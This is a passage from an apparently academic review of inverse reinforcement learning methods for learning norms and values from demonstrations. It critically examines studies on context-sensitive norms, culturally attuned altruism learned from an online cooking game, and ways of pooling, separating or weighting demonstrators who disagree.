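In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues extended Grab a Milk into a cocktail party, this time using IRL. They were concerned with norms that apply only in some contexts. For example, a privacy norm matters when a robot enters a bathroom that may be occupied, but not when it enters the kitchen.

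The obvious solution is to add the context to the state, but this makes the problem much larger. The party takes place on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. With five guests who either want service or don't, there are 32 possible contexts and 7,200 combined states. Guo and colleagues instead kept the context separate. Their method learns several reward functions over the 225 squares, and a neural network that decides how much each one counts at a given moment:

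R(s, c) = Σₖ uₖ(s, c) θₖ · φ(s)

Here c is the context, θₖ is the list of weights in reward function k, and uₖ is that function's share. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. In some scenarios, the agent uses only the reward function with the largest share. The method adjusts the weights and the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

The time each round of calculation takes grows with the square of the number of states. With one reward function for the kitchen and one for each guest, that time is proportional to 6 × 225², or about 300,000, compared with 7,200², or about 52 million, for a single reward function over 7,200 states.

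The saving depends on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the context. That assumption is doubtful even at a party, since serving a guest should change whether the guest wants service, and it fails for many moral choices. Making a promise, for example, changes which norms apply later.

In the party scenario, the robot has to reach the kitchen. If any guests want a drink or snack, it should serve the nearest of them, and otherwise it should keep out of everyone's way. In the second scenario, a supply car follows a marathon runner along a three-lane track. The car has four time steps to reach a supply point when the runner stops there, but should stay away if the runner passes through. A programmed expert generated 500 demonstrations for each scenario.

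Guo and colleagues compared their context-sensitive method with Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and a maximum-likelihood version of IRL. With a single guest or supply point, all four learned to help every time help was needed, but learning when to stay away was harder. At the party, all four interrupted the guest less often as training went on, though maximum entropy did somewhat worse than the others. In the marathon, the context-sensitive agent never interrupted the runner, while the maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood agents did not learn to interrupt less often.

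With five guests or supply points, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood IRL were too slow to include. Bayesian IRL also handled the party, but in the marathon it helped less often than the context-sensitive agent. Its interruption rate stayed constant because the car never caught up with the runner. An agent can have a low interruption rate because it never reaches anyone, so a low rate means little unless the agent also helps.

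The context-sensitive agent's helping rate in the marathon rose, with occasional setbacks, until it matched the expert's. When there were several supply points, its interruption rate began at zero, rose as it learned to approach the runner, and then took a few hundred episodes to fall to what Guo and colleagues call a relatively low level. The expert's rate was zero throughout. If training had stopped as soon as the agent learned to help, it would still have interrupted too often.

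Like feature expectations, these rates are averages of things the designer chose to count. They do not show whether the agent took the expert's action at each step, or even whether it helped in the same cases. Guo and colleagues also did not compare the agent with a behavioural clone, so it is unclear how much the agent gained from inferring rewards.

The test episodes had new combinations of needs, and the agent had to switch between helping and staying away as those needs changed. This is harder than repeating a fixed route, but the map and norms were the same as in training, and the demonstrations had already covered both kinds of behaviour.

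Each scenario also had only one expert, so the experiment could not show whether the agent would learn a different choice from another expert's demonstrations. Another waiter might serve whoever has been waiting longest, which many people would consider fairer than serving the nearest guest. The network receives each guest's current status and distance but not how long the guest has waited, so the agent could not learn that choice however many demonstrations it saw.

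## Learning two groups' sharing behaviour from an online game

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (December 2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recorded 300 people in the United States playing a cooking game in which they could help another player at some disadvantage to themselves. The researchers then used IRL to learn one reward function from the 190 players who identified as White and another from the 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the agent with the second reward function to be more generous, because earlier research describes Latinos in the US as more inclined to put others' welfare ahead of personal gain.

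### The game and the players

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but then has less time for their own soups.

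Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds, and on the right in the second. They did not know that the other chef was a program. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, it left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants and gave the rest nothing.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup and White participants 0.14. The difference is statistically significant (P < 0.001), but sharing varied much more within each group than between the groups, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. The published test statistic (F = 11.81) implies that group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing.

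People also shared more after playing with a generous partner. Those who received help in the second round shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while those who received none shared about as many as before. If the helped players started near the overall average of 0.18 onions per soup, one minute with a helpful partner raised their sharing by more than the difference between the two groups in the study. That difference was statistically significant only in the first round, which the team used for training.

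Participants on the main recruitment platform received two dollars for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that these low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They also did not ask participants what they believed about the other chef. Someone who guessed it was a program might have ignored its calls for help without being selfish.

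### The gender balance

Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White group and 51.8 per cent of the Latino group. Men shared more than women in the first round, so the difference in gender balance could explain part of the gap between the groups. In an appendix, Oliveira and colleagues put the gender difference at about 10 per cent and describe it as double the group effect, but these two statements are hard to reconcile. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, gender balance would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the groups. If men shared 0.20 more, double the raw gap, gender balance would account for about half of the gap.

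The researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation, and Latino participants still shared significantly more. This largely answers the objection for the participants but not for the agents, because the paper describes no similar adjustment to the recordings used for IRL. One agent learned from a group that was mostly women and the other from a group with nearly as many men as women, so part of the difference between their reward functions may come from gender.

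### From recordings to reward functions

The team cut the first-round recordings into short traces. Each trace begins when a participant picks up an onion and ends when the participant puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. There were 2,958 traces, about ten per person. The researchers labelled the 476 traces (16 per cent) that ended at the bridge "altruistic".

These totals are difficult to reconcile with the published averages. If 2,482 onions went into participants' own pots, they made at most 827 soups, so they shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, about three times the published average of 0.18. An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of totals, and the average may exclude people who shared onions but never finished a soup. The paper does not explain the difference.

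The team made four datasets from the traces: all traces from White participants, all traces from Latino participants, only the altruistic traces, and only the non-altruistic traces. The last two provided reference agents that always share or never share. The team trained a reward function on each dataset with deep maximum-entropy IRL, using a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units.

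Its input was a list of 18 numbers describing the state of the game:

- the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (two numbers each);
- the direction the chef is facing (four numbers);
- whether the chef is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove, and how far along it (four numbers);
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef has an onion, and whether the other chef has one (one number each).

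The researchers chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on training results. The list leaves out the other chef's call for help, so an agent could not learn to share when asked and cook otherwise. It also leaves out the scores and the time remaining, so the algorithm could not distinguish a participant who helped only when comfortably ahead from one who helped at random.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may also capture fairness, since one chef has the harder kitchen. This cannot be tested with their data, because every training trace comes from a game with the same unequal kitchens, and there is no comparison to show whether participants would have shared less if the kitchens had been equal.

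The team checked the fit by using mean squared error to compare the states each learned policy passed through with those in the human traces. The paper does not report this error or the share of held-out traces in which an agent put the onion where the participant did.

### The sharing ratio

The paper's main measure of an agent's altruism is instead the sharing ratio. For a trajectory τ with n steps, the researchers first compute the average reward

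ART(τ) = (1/n) Σ norm(r(t))

where r(t) is the learned reward at step t and norm rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. They then divide the average for sharing trajectories by the average for cooking trajectories:

SR = ART(sharing) / ART(cooking)

A ratio of 0.8 would mean that a step towards sharing an onion earns, on average, 80 per cent as much as a step towards cooking it.

The always-sharing agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the never-sharing agent. The always-sharing and never-sharing agents did not reach ratios of 1 and 0 because both kinds of trajectory include features, such as holding an onion, that earn some reward wherever the onion ends up.

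A working algorithm should produce this order, because two of the datasets contain only one kind of trace and the Latino dataset presumably contains a larger share of altruistic traces than the White one. The result is therefore a useful check that the training worked. However, the study used only one reward function per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the ratios would change if the team repeated the training.

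The ratio also does not measure how often an agent shares, because it compares rewards. According to the paper's text, the sharing and cooking trajectories came from human play, so the researchers calculated the agents' rewards for what people did in the game. A figure caption describes those trajectories as the agents' own, but the ratio would still compare rewards.

Two agents can have different ratios and behave identically. Suppose one reward function gives an average of 0.5 per step for cooking and 0.3 for sharing, and another gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the sharing-to-cooking ratios are 0.6 and 0.8. If the two routes are equally long, an agent that always takes the one with the higher reward will cook every onion under both reward functions.

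When the routes differ in length, the sharing ratio can favour the option an agent would not choose, because the ratio averages reward over steps while the agent maximises total reward. Three steps to the bridge at 0.4 each total 1.2, and five steps to the stove at 0.3 each total 1.5. The sharing ratio is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, which favours sharing, but an agent choosing only between those two routes would cook.

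A direct test would be to have each agent play many one-minute rounds, count the onions it shared per soup, and compare the results with the participants' published averages of 0.24 and 0.14. The paper reports no such count. An appendix shows one example from each agent: the Latino-trained agent leaves an onion on the bridge, and the White-trained agent puts one in its own pot. On average, both groups of participants kept the great majority of their onions, so an agent that usually shared would imitate the Latino participants poorly.

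Public accounts of the study claim more than the paper does. A University of Washington press release (2025) states that the Latino-trained agent gave away more onions and that each agent learned its group's "degree of altruism". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) quotes Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, recalling that the researchers had the trained AI play the participants' game and found it "more generous" after training on the Latino or altruistic data. The agents may well have behaved this way, but the published ratios establish only an order, not the degree of altruism.

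### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues accept that supervised learning could also have reproduced each group's average behaviour in the original game. To test whether the reward functions carry over to new situations, they designed six new layouts by moving the player, the onion store and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one.

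The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six layouts, with no further training of the reward functions. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the three layouts where sharing was quicker, which is plausible behaviour for someone who considers how long helping will take.

The six measurements are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same two reward functions. If the Latino-trained network gives more reward for an onion on the bridge, it will tend to do so wherever the bridge is. The measure also requires sharing and cooking trajectories for each new kitchen. People had played only in the original kitchen, and the paper does not report where the other trajectories came from.

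For the same reason, nobody knows whether Latino participants would have shared more than White participants in the new layouts. The team did not test a behavioural clone there either. They could not have used the sharing ratio to score a clone, because a clone has no reward function, but they could have counted the onions that each kind of agent shared.

### The weight on the other chef's onion

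Players earn points by putting onions in the pot, and both groups' reward functions gave onions there a high value. The Latino group's function gave more value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion. With the value of onions in the pot scaled to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

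Oliveira and colleagues say this makes the system more explainable, since someone maintaining it could inspect such values and notice a problem. But a neural network has no short list of weights, and the paper does not explain how the team reduced the network to one number per feature.

It is also unclear what the 0.27 and 0.08 measure. A trace ends as soon as the participant puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up, so any onion the other chef holds during a trace is an earlier one, which may have been a gift or come from its own store. The numbers could partly reflect where the other chef was when participants made their choices, rather than how much they wanted it to have an onion.

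### Keep or donate

Oliveira and colleagues also applied these values to a problem about money. At each of 100 steps, an agent either keeps its savings or donates 1 unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the poorer agent with 2. At every step, each agent loses either 1 unit, with probability 0.8, or 2 units, with probability 0.2. On paydays, which come every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2.

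On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has very little to spare. The second agent earns 0.25 and also spends 1.2, so it will soon run out of money without help.

The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". They kept the learned values and added a 1-point penalty for letting the agent's own balance fall to zero. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then found a policy for each set of values.

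If the penalty applies at every step without money, the agent loses 2 points at each such step, 1 from the penalty and 1 that it would have earned for having money. The last column of the table shows how many extra steps without money a donor would accept to give the other agent one extra step with money, ignoring discounting.

| Agent | Value of the other having money | Value of having money itself | Steps without money it would accept |
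|---|---|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Always shares | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Latino-trained agent is willing to take more than three times as much risk as the White-trained agent. As expected from this difference, it donated more often over 100 test episodes. In example episodes, the agents also donated more when they had more money and when the other agent had run out. The Latino-trained agent still donated more often when the team doubled the length of the episodes or changed the probabilities of the expenses.

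The agents' behaviour is sensible, but most of it follows directly from the numbers in the table. Any agent with 0.27 instead of 0.08 has a stronger reason to donate, whether those numbers came from cultural groups or a designer's guess. The extra runs varied the expenses and episode length, but not the choice of features, which is the more doubtful step.

Oliveira and colleagues decided by hand that an onion in a pot corresponds to money in one's own account; the agent did not learn this. They acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and write that future agents should learn general features from many tasks. Their result depends on a person or program making this association correctly. It would be useful to know how sensitive the result is to other reasonable choices, such as using the learned value of an onion on the bridge, which is closer to an act of giving.

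The always-sharing row is also odd, because that agent learned only from traces in which people gave their onions away, yet it values having the resource itself at a full 1. This suggests that the team set or rescaled the reference agents' values instead of taking them directly from the learned rewards.

No people played the donation game, so the agents' behaviour is a prediction that Latino participants would donate more than White participants. The researchers recommend testing it, and write that the AI would be "culturally misaligned" if people behaved differently. They suggest this could happen because Maasai men in East Africa play a standard economic trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Framing can alter how generous people are, and switching from onions to money changes much more than the framing.

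### How far the researchers take the result

Oliveira and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They note that it covers two groups and one behaviour, in a simple game with one obvious way to be kind, and that many real dilemmas have no clearly right answer. Their claims also narrowed between versions, from learning "human value systems" in the title of the 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, to "altruistic cultural values" in the published title.

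Senior researcher Rajesh Rao is more optimistic in the University of Washington's press release. He expects the approach to scale with more data and suggests that a company could use it to fine-tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. The experiment offers little evidence about how much data that would take, which the paper lists as an open question.

The researchers also discuss two dangers. An agent that learns from a group can pick up the group's prejudices, so they suggest filtering what the agent learns from and what it does. These filters would have to come from a source other than the group's recorded behaviour. The second danger is that someone could use an agent that imitates people's cultures to win the trust of a very large number of people at once.

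## Combining or separating demonstrators who disagree

Each reward function from the cooking game described the average of a group whose members differed widely. The same problem arises whenever an agent treats several people's records as if they came from one demonstrator.

Suppose ten people have each faced the burning building once. Leaving is not an option here, which keeps the arithmetic short. Seven people have the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0) and saved the three strangers. The other three have the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and kept the promise. A maximum-entropy learner that pools the ten records gives saving the strangers a probability of 70 per cent and keeping the promise 30 per cent, although none of the ten people decides at random like this.

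The pooled reward function can do worse in a new fire. In a fire with only two strangers, all ten people would keep the promise, but an agent with weights of (3, 1.15, 0), which fit the pooled records, would break it 46 per cent of the time.

Driving simulations show a similar effect. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) trained one agent on equal shares of program-generated egoistic, prosocial and altruistic driving. On a small grid, the agent stopped before the intersection and never crossed, even when the road was empty. In a more realistic simulator, it reached its destination in 23.6 per cent of runs, crashed in 18 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. The egoistic demonstrator reached its destination in 70 per cent of runs and the prosocial one in 54 per cent.

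Some researchers pool demonstrations from people who disagree and study when this is safe. Others learn a separate reward function for each person or group. Still others combine several learned rewards or norms into one policy.

### Pooling like-minded teachers

Noothigattu and colleagues proved in 2021 that pooling works well when the demonstrators, whom they call teachers, are like-minded. They assume that there is one underlying list of weights, w\*, and that teacher i acts on a slightly different list:

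wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is random variation, drawn independently for each teacher. Each teacher follows the best policy for his or her own weights, and the agent sees one episode from each.

The proof compares the agent with the uniform mixture, which gives every teacher's policy an equal share. Suppose the agent's feature expectations come within ε/3 of the teachers' average. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's value by the shared weights is within ε of the uniform mixture's, provided that the episodes are long enough and the number of teachers is at least

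n = 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where d is the number of features. The theorem covers both Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum-entropy IRL. For three features, a single step, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 80,000 people. With a discount factor of 0.9 it requires about 8 million, each recorded for 60 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the number may be large, but point to an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that drew on data from 1.3 million people.

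A second theorem shows that the uniform mixture is itself a good policy. If the variation in each weight follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mixture's expected value falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount proportional to dσ.

The burning building example shows why the loss can be small. If the shared weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0) and σ is 0.1, about 80 per cent of teachers save the strangers and 20 per cent keep the promise. The two choices are worth 0.6 and 0.5 under the shared weights, so the mixture loses only 0.02 on average compared with always saving the strangers. Small variations in the weights change a teacher's choice only when two options are nearly equal in value, so the wrong choice loses little value.

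Adding more teachers doesn't remove this loss. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three actions and two features. The first action is a compromise that scores 0.5 on both features. Each of the other two scores 1 on one feature and below 0 on the other. If the shared weights are equal, the compromise is best, but random variation leads some teachers to favour one feature strongly and choose one of the other two actions. With suitable numbers, a third of the teachers choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two features so that a different list of shared weights produces the same three-way split, although another action is best. Even with unlimited teachers, an algorithm could not tell which list is correct, so in the worst case no algorithm can beat the uniform mixture.

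### When teachers hold opposed principles

These guarantees measure success by the shared weights, which is a problem if people have no shared weights. Suppose that half the teachers are savers and half are promise keepers. Their average weights are (0.6, 0.55, 0), and each person's weight on promises differs from the average by 0.25. This example satisfies the theorem's formal conditions. Under the average weights, keeping the promise is worth 0.75 and saving the strangers is worth 0.6, so the highest-scoring policy always keeps the promise. Half the teachers would reject that policy, and none of the teachers has the average weights that justify it.

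When teachers disagree about whether something is good or bad, their weights can cancel out. If half the teachers give obeying an order a weight of 0.8 and the other half give it −0.8, the average is zero. The shared reward function then neither rewards nor penalizes obeying, although every teacher cares a great deal about it. The bound is also too loose to be useful here, because the variation is as large as the weights.

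Noothigattu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, warning that pooling people with "wildly divergent reward functions" may not produce coherent behaviour. They defend the assumption with the philosopher John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar. Competent speakers know the same rules but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and Rawls thought that people's moral behaviour might likewise be an imperfect version of rules they share. This may describe someone who forgets a promise, but the three promise keepers chose as they did because of what they value, and a learner built on this assumption would treat their choice as an error.

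### Grouping demonstrations by intention

Multiple-intention IRL drops the assumption of a single reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babeş, Marivate and others, 2011) introduced an early version. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes the method as sorting the recorded courses of action into clusters and inferring a reward function for each cluster.

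The difficulty is that the agent knows neither the groups nor their rewards at the start. Koev writes the problem as finding the reward functions R₁ to R_K and the group zᵢ of each record τᵢ that maximise

Π p(τᵢ | R_zᵢ) p(zᵢ)

Here p(zᵢ) is the prior probability of the group, and p(τᵢ | R) is the probability of the record under a reward function, given for example by the maximum-entropy formula. The usual solution is expectation-maximisation. The agent uses its current reward functions to estimate how likely each record is to belong to each group, then refits each group's reward function, weighting each record by that probability. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

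Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and keeping the promise is 30 per cent likely under group A's current reward function and 80 per cent likely under group B's. A demonstrator who kept the promise in four fires out of five then has a 94 per cent probability of belonging to group B. If the demonstrator had faced only one fire and kept the promise, the probability would be 73 per cent.

The agent may be unable to group people from one record each, because the ten original records fit two consistent groups exactly as well as one group that chooses at random. It needs several records from each person and must know which records came from the same person. If it clusters single episodes instead, it may treat someone like Clara as two different people.

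Koev also objects that when neural networks represent the rewards, the clusters may reflect the sorting procedure more than any real difference in intention. Koev adds that the method gives the designer several reward functions but no way to decide which one a robot should use.

Researchers can also define the groups themselves, as in the cooking-game study, but sorting people by ethnicity leaves generous and selfish players in the same group.

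### Learning each person's weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate list of weights for each agent. To keep the lists comparable, they assume that each value means the same thing to every agent.

In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. The weights depend on the units, so "twice as important" would mean something different if the designer measured efficiency on another scale.

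The first of the method's two algorithms learns what each value means. It uses comparisons because demonstrations reveal too little. If an expert always chooses action a, the agent can't tell whether b or c is the better of the rest. Each comparison takes two courses of action, τ and τ′, and gives a number for how much better the first one serves the value:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

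where A is the true score. For scores of 2 and 1, y is 0.73. A neural network learns a score for each state and action that reproduces these numbers. People could not supply such exact numbers, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest calculating them from ratings on a simple scale.

The second algorithm keeps these scores fixed and uses deep maximum-entropy IRL to learn only the weights. It adjusts them until the learned policy takes each action in each state about as often as the agent does.

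The firefighting test has 400 states and five actions. Its two values are professionalism and "proximity", the drive to save lives whatever the consequences. Evacuating an occupied building usually earns 1 point for proximity, but it earns fewer points for professionalism as the fire gets stronger. As printed, the formula also subtracts professionalism points when the firefighter knows the building well, which seems to be the reverse of the intended effect. A learner can't correct such a mistake and will reproduce it, because it treats the supplied comparisons as true.

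The road test has 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons for the firefighters and 7,000 for the roads, and repeated each experiment ten times. They then tested the learned meanings on 1,000 random pairs of courses of action, using various weights. The learned scores ranked at least 98.7 per cent of the pairs correctly for the firefighters and all of them for the roads.

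| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.201, 0.800) | 99.5% |
| Firefighter | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.800, 0.201) | 99.4% |
| Driver | (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
| Driver | (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |

The learned weights for all six firefighters were within 0.002 of the true values. The ten drivers' weights were less accurate, although the learned policies chose exactly the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, but the algorithm gave it a weight of 0.148. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the driver's routes look like those of someone who cares about both.

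These are close to ideal conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the second algorithm the agents' exact policies instead of recorded trips, which is equivalent to unlimited demonstrations. The firefighters also chose at random, with probabilities set by the same formula that the learner assumes, so their choices probably revealed how strong their preferences were, as well as their order. The researchers have tried a similar method on real data about one-off decisions, but not yet on real data about decisions made over several steps.

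### Steering a mixed dataset

Koev's own method does not sort the drivers. The designer decides in advance how considerate the car should be, and the agent looks for a reward function that fits the mixed data and leans towards that choice. The target reward is

R = cos α × r_own + sin α × r_social

where r_own rewards the car's own progress and r_social rewards giving way and penalises forcing others to brake. An angle α of 0° counts only the car's progress, 90° counts only its effect on others, and 45° weighs the two equally. During training, the agent pays a penalty for the squared difference between its learned reward and a scaled version of this target.

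On the small grid, an agent with a target of 0° rushed through the intersection, and one with a target of 45° stopped when other cars were close. With a target of 90°, the agent never crossed, and neither did the agent trained on the mixed data without a target. In the simulator, the 0° agent crashed in 29 per cent of runs, as often as the egoistic demonstrator, but arrived in only 55 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the demonstrator. The 45° agent crashed in 23 per cent of runs and arrived in 46 per cent, compared with 25 and 54 per cent for the prosocial demonstrator.

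Koev checks the result by computing an angle from the rewards each agent collected. In the simulator, the 0° and 45° agents scored 0° and 30°. On the grid, the three agents scored −42°, 39° and 152°, so two of them were far from their targets. The measure may cause part of this gap. A car that optimizes only its own progress will often make others brake, which gives it a negative social reward and an angle below zero even when it behaves exactly as the designer intended.

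### Asking someone to weigh the rewards

A robot that serves everyone needs a single policy. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) builds one by asking a person how to weigh the reward functions that AIRL has learned from each demonstrator. To put these functions on a similar scale, it divides each one by the total reward that the policy trained to imitate that demonstrator receives.

The agent starts with every list of non-negative weights of length at most 1 equally likely. It practises with the average weights and occasionally shows the person two of its own courses of action. The person picks one, and the agent updates its beliefs on the assumption that

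p(τ preferred to τ′ | w) = exp(w · r(τ)) / (exp(w · r(τ)) + exp(w · r(τ′)))

where r lists the total rewards under each demonstrator's reward function. The agent chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights, which keeps the number of questions low.

Peschl and colleagues also proved that, for fixed weights that add up to 1, a combined policy of this kind minimises the weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from the demonstrators' modelled behaviour. Suppose one demonstrator leaves the building in 20 per cent of fires and another in 0.1 per cent. The uniform mixture of the two leaves in 10 per cent, whereas the combined policy with equal weights leaves in only 1.6 per cent, because it largely avoids anything that either demonstrator almost never does.

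In the first experiment, Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a six-by-six grid to help six lost people, and it also earns a hand-written reward for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher. The researchers learned a reward for helping from 50 demonstrations by a program. They then answered 25 questions automatically, always preferring to save more people and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A method that learned from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 questions, but it started at a disadvantage because it had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward.

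Emergency has only one demonstrator, but the second experiment, Delivery, has two. Both are programs that avoid breaking vases, but one helps people and the other cleans dirty tiles. The agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to divide among deliveries, helping and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of priorities from 1 to 3 for the three activities, with 25 questions each time, and most of the resulting policies closely matched the requested proportions.

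They also tried to corrupt the agent by always preferring the course of action that broke more vases, using only the two learned rewards. The number of broken vases still fell, because both demonstrators avoided vases and so no positive weighting of their rewards favoured breaking them. This protection applies only to conduct on which every demonstrator agrees.

The disagreement in Delivery is also mild, because helping and cleaning compete for time but neither demonstrator objects to the other's activity. Two demonstrators who disagreed about whether to break a promise would be a harder test. Real people would answer less consistently than the program did. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the match with the requested priorities became much worse.

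### Switching between policies

An earlier method, policy orchestration (Noothigattu et al., 2019), combines policies instead of rewards. According to Peschl and colleagues, it learns ethical behaviour through IRL and then alternates between ethical actions and actions that maximise the task reward. The designer sets the balance by hand, whereas MORAL infers it from the answers.

Switching makes the agent easier to interpret, because each action comes from one policy or the other, but it can miss a good compromise. Suppose an agent can help three people and deliver nothing, deliver three parcels and help nobody, or help two people and deliver two parcels. The ethical policy chooses the first option and the task policy chooses the second. Alternating between them gives an average of 1.5 people helped and 1.5 parcels delivered. An agent that adds the two rewards chooses the third option, which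 helps more people and delivers more parcels than alternating does.

### Weighing norms that conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz study conflicts between the norms of a single demonstrator. Their method, inverse norm conflict resolution, starts with a list of norms in temporal logic and infers a weight for how much each one matters. Breaking a norm carries a penalty, roughly the number of time steps the agent would have to ignore for its behaviour to comply, with later steps discounted. The total penalty is the weighted sum over all the norms. The learner looks for weights under which behaviour with a low total penalty resembles what the demonstrator did.

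The test used a three-by-three grid. A programmed demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms, which were to always be in the "good" cell at the top left and never be in the "bad" cell between the start and the good cell. If avoiding the bad cell had less than about 1.8 times the weight of being in the good one, the demonstrator walked straight through the bad cell. Between 1.8 and 9.5 times, it went through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 times, it went around the right-hand side. Above 14 times, it did not go to the good cell.

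The researchers tested one set of weights from each range, with ten episodes of ten steps. The learner reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in the first three cases but made mistakes in some states in the fourth. It recovered the weights less accurately than the behaviour. For a demonstrator who weighted the two norms equally, it estimated twice as much weight on the good cell, because both sets of weights produce a path straight through the bad cell.

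A designer with demonstrations from several people could run the method on each person separately and compare the resulting weights. Pooling the demonstrations would lose how many people chose each action, because the method records only which actions were taken at least once in a given state and treats them all as equally acceptable. If 95 people turned left and five turned right, the learner's target would be an even split. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, so a long list covering everybody's principles would be impractical.

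### What a person in the minority gets

These methods treat the three promise keepers in the group of ten very differently. The table shows how often a robot would keep the promise in the original fire under each method, as calculated from the running example.

| Method | How often the robot keeps the promise |
|---|---|
| Pool the records and match the averages | 3 fires in 10 |
| Pool the records and take the action with the highest reward | Never |
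| Learn separately, one robot per person | Always for the promise keepers, never for the savers |
| Combine the rewards and take the action with the highest total | Always if the promise keepers' reward has more than 29% of the weight, otherwise never |

Matching the averages gives the minority a share of the outcomes proportional to its size. However, the robot still breaks promises in most fires, and it decides by chance, which both sides may find unacceptable.

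Separate learning serves the minority best as long as everyone can have their own robot, but the result still depends on how the designer draws the groups. If an algorithm sorts 60 savers, 38 promise keepers and two people who always leave into two groups, it will probably put the last two in a group that doesn't describe them. Learning individual weights avoids this problem but assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. One person may think fairness means dividing work equally, and another that it means giving back as much as one receives. If the comparisons reflect the majority's meaning, no weight on "fairness" will correctly describe a person who holds the other one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of shared meanings can fail in multicultural societies.

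Combining rewards can give a minority more influence than its size suggests. The last row of the table uses MORAL's scaling, which divides each person's rewards by that person's best result. A saver loses 17 per cent of their best result if the promise is kept, and a promise keeper loses 40 per cent if it is broken. If the weights match the group sizes, 70 per cent savers and 30 per cent promise keepers, the promise keepers narrowly win (0.883 to 0.880). They would lose in a dilemma where they cared less than the majority did. This resembles a compromise between people who care about different things, but it requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and a few recorded choices are poor evidence of that strength.

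MORAL sets the weights from one person's answers, not from the number of demonstrators on each side. That person can reduce the minority's weight to almost nothing. If that person is a saver who consistently prefers saving the strangers, the robot will learn to break the promise every time. In the fire with two strangers, where all ten people agree, the combined reward favors keeping the promise whatever weights that person's answers produce.

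## Why different rewards explain the same choice

Two agents can make the same choice as a demonstrator in one fire and choose differently from each other in the next, because they learned different explanations for that choice. Suppose the demonstrator always returns to the one person in the burning building. Weights of (0, 1, 0) explain this by counting only the promise. Weights of (1, 0.7, 0) explain it equally well, although they also count saving people. If there are six strangers instead of three, saving them scores 2 on the first feature. An agent with the first weights still returns to the one person, but an agent with the second weights saves the strangers.

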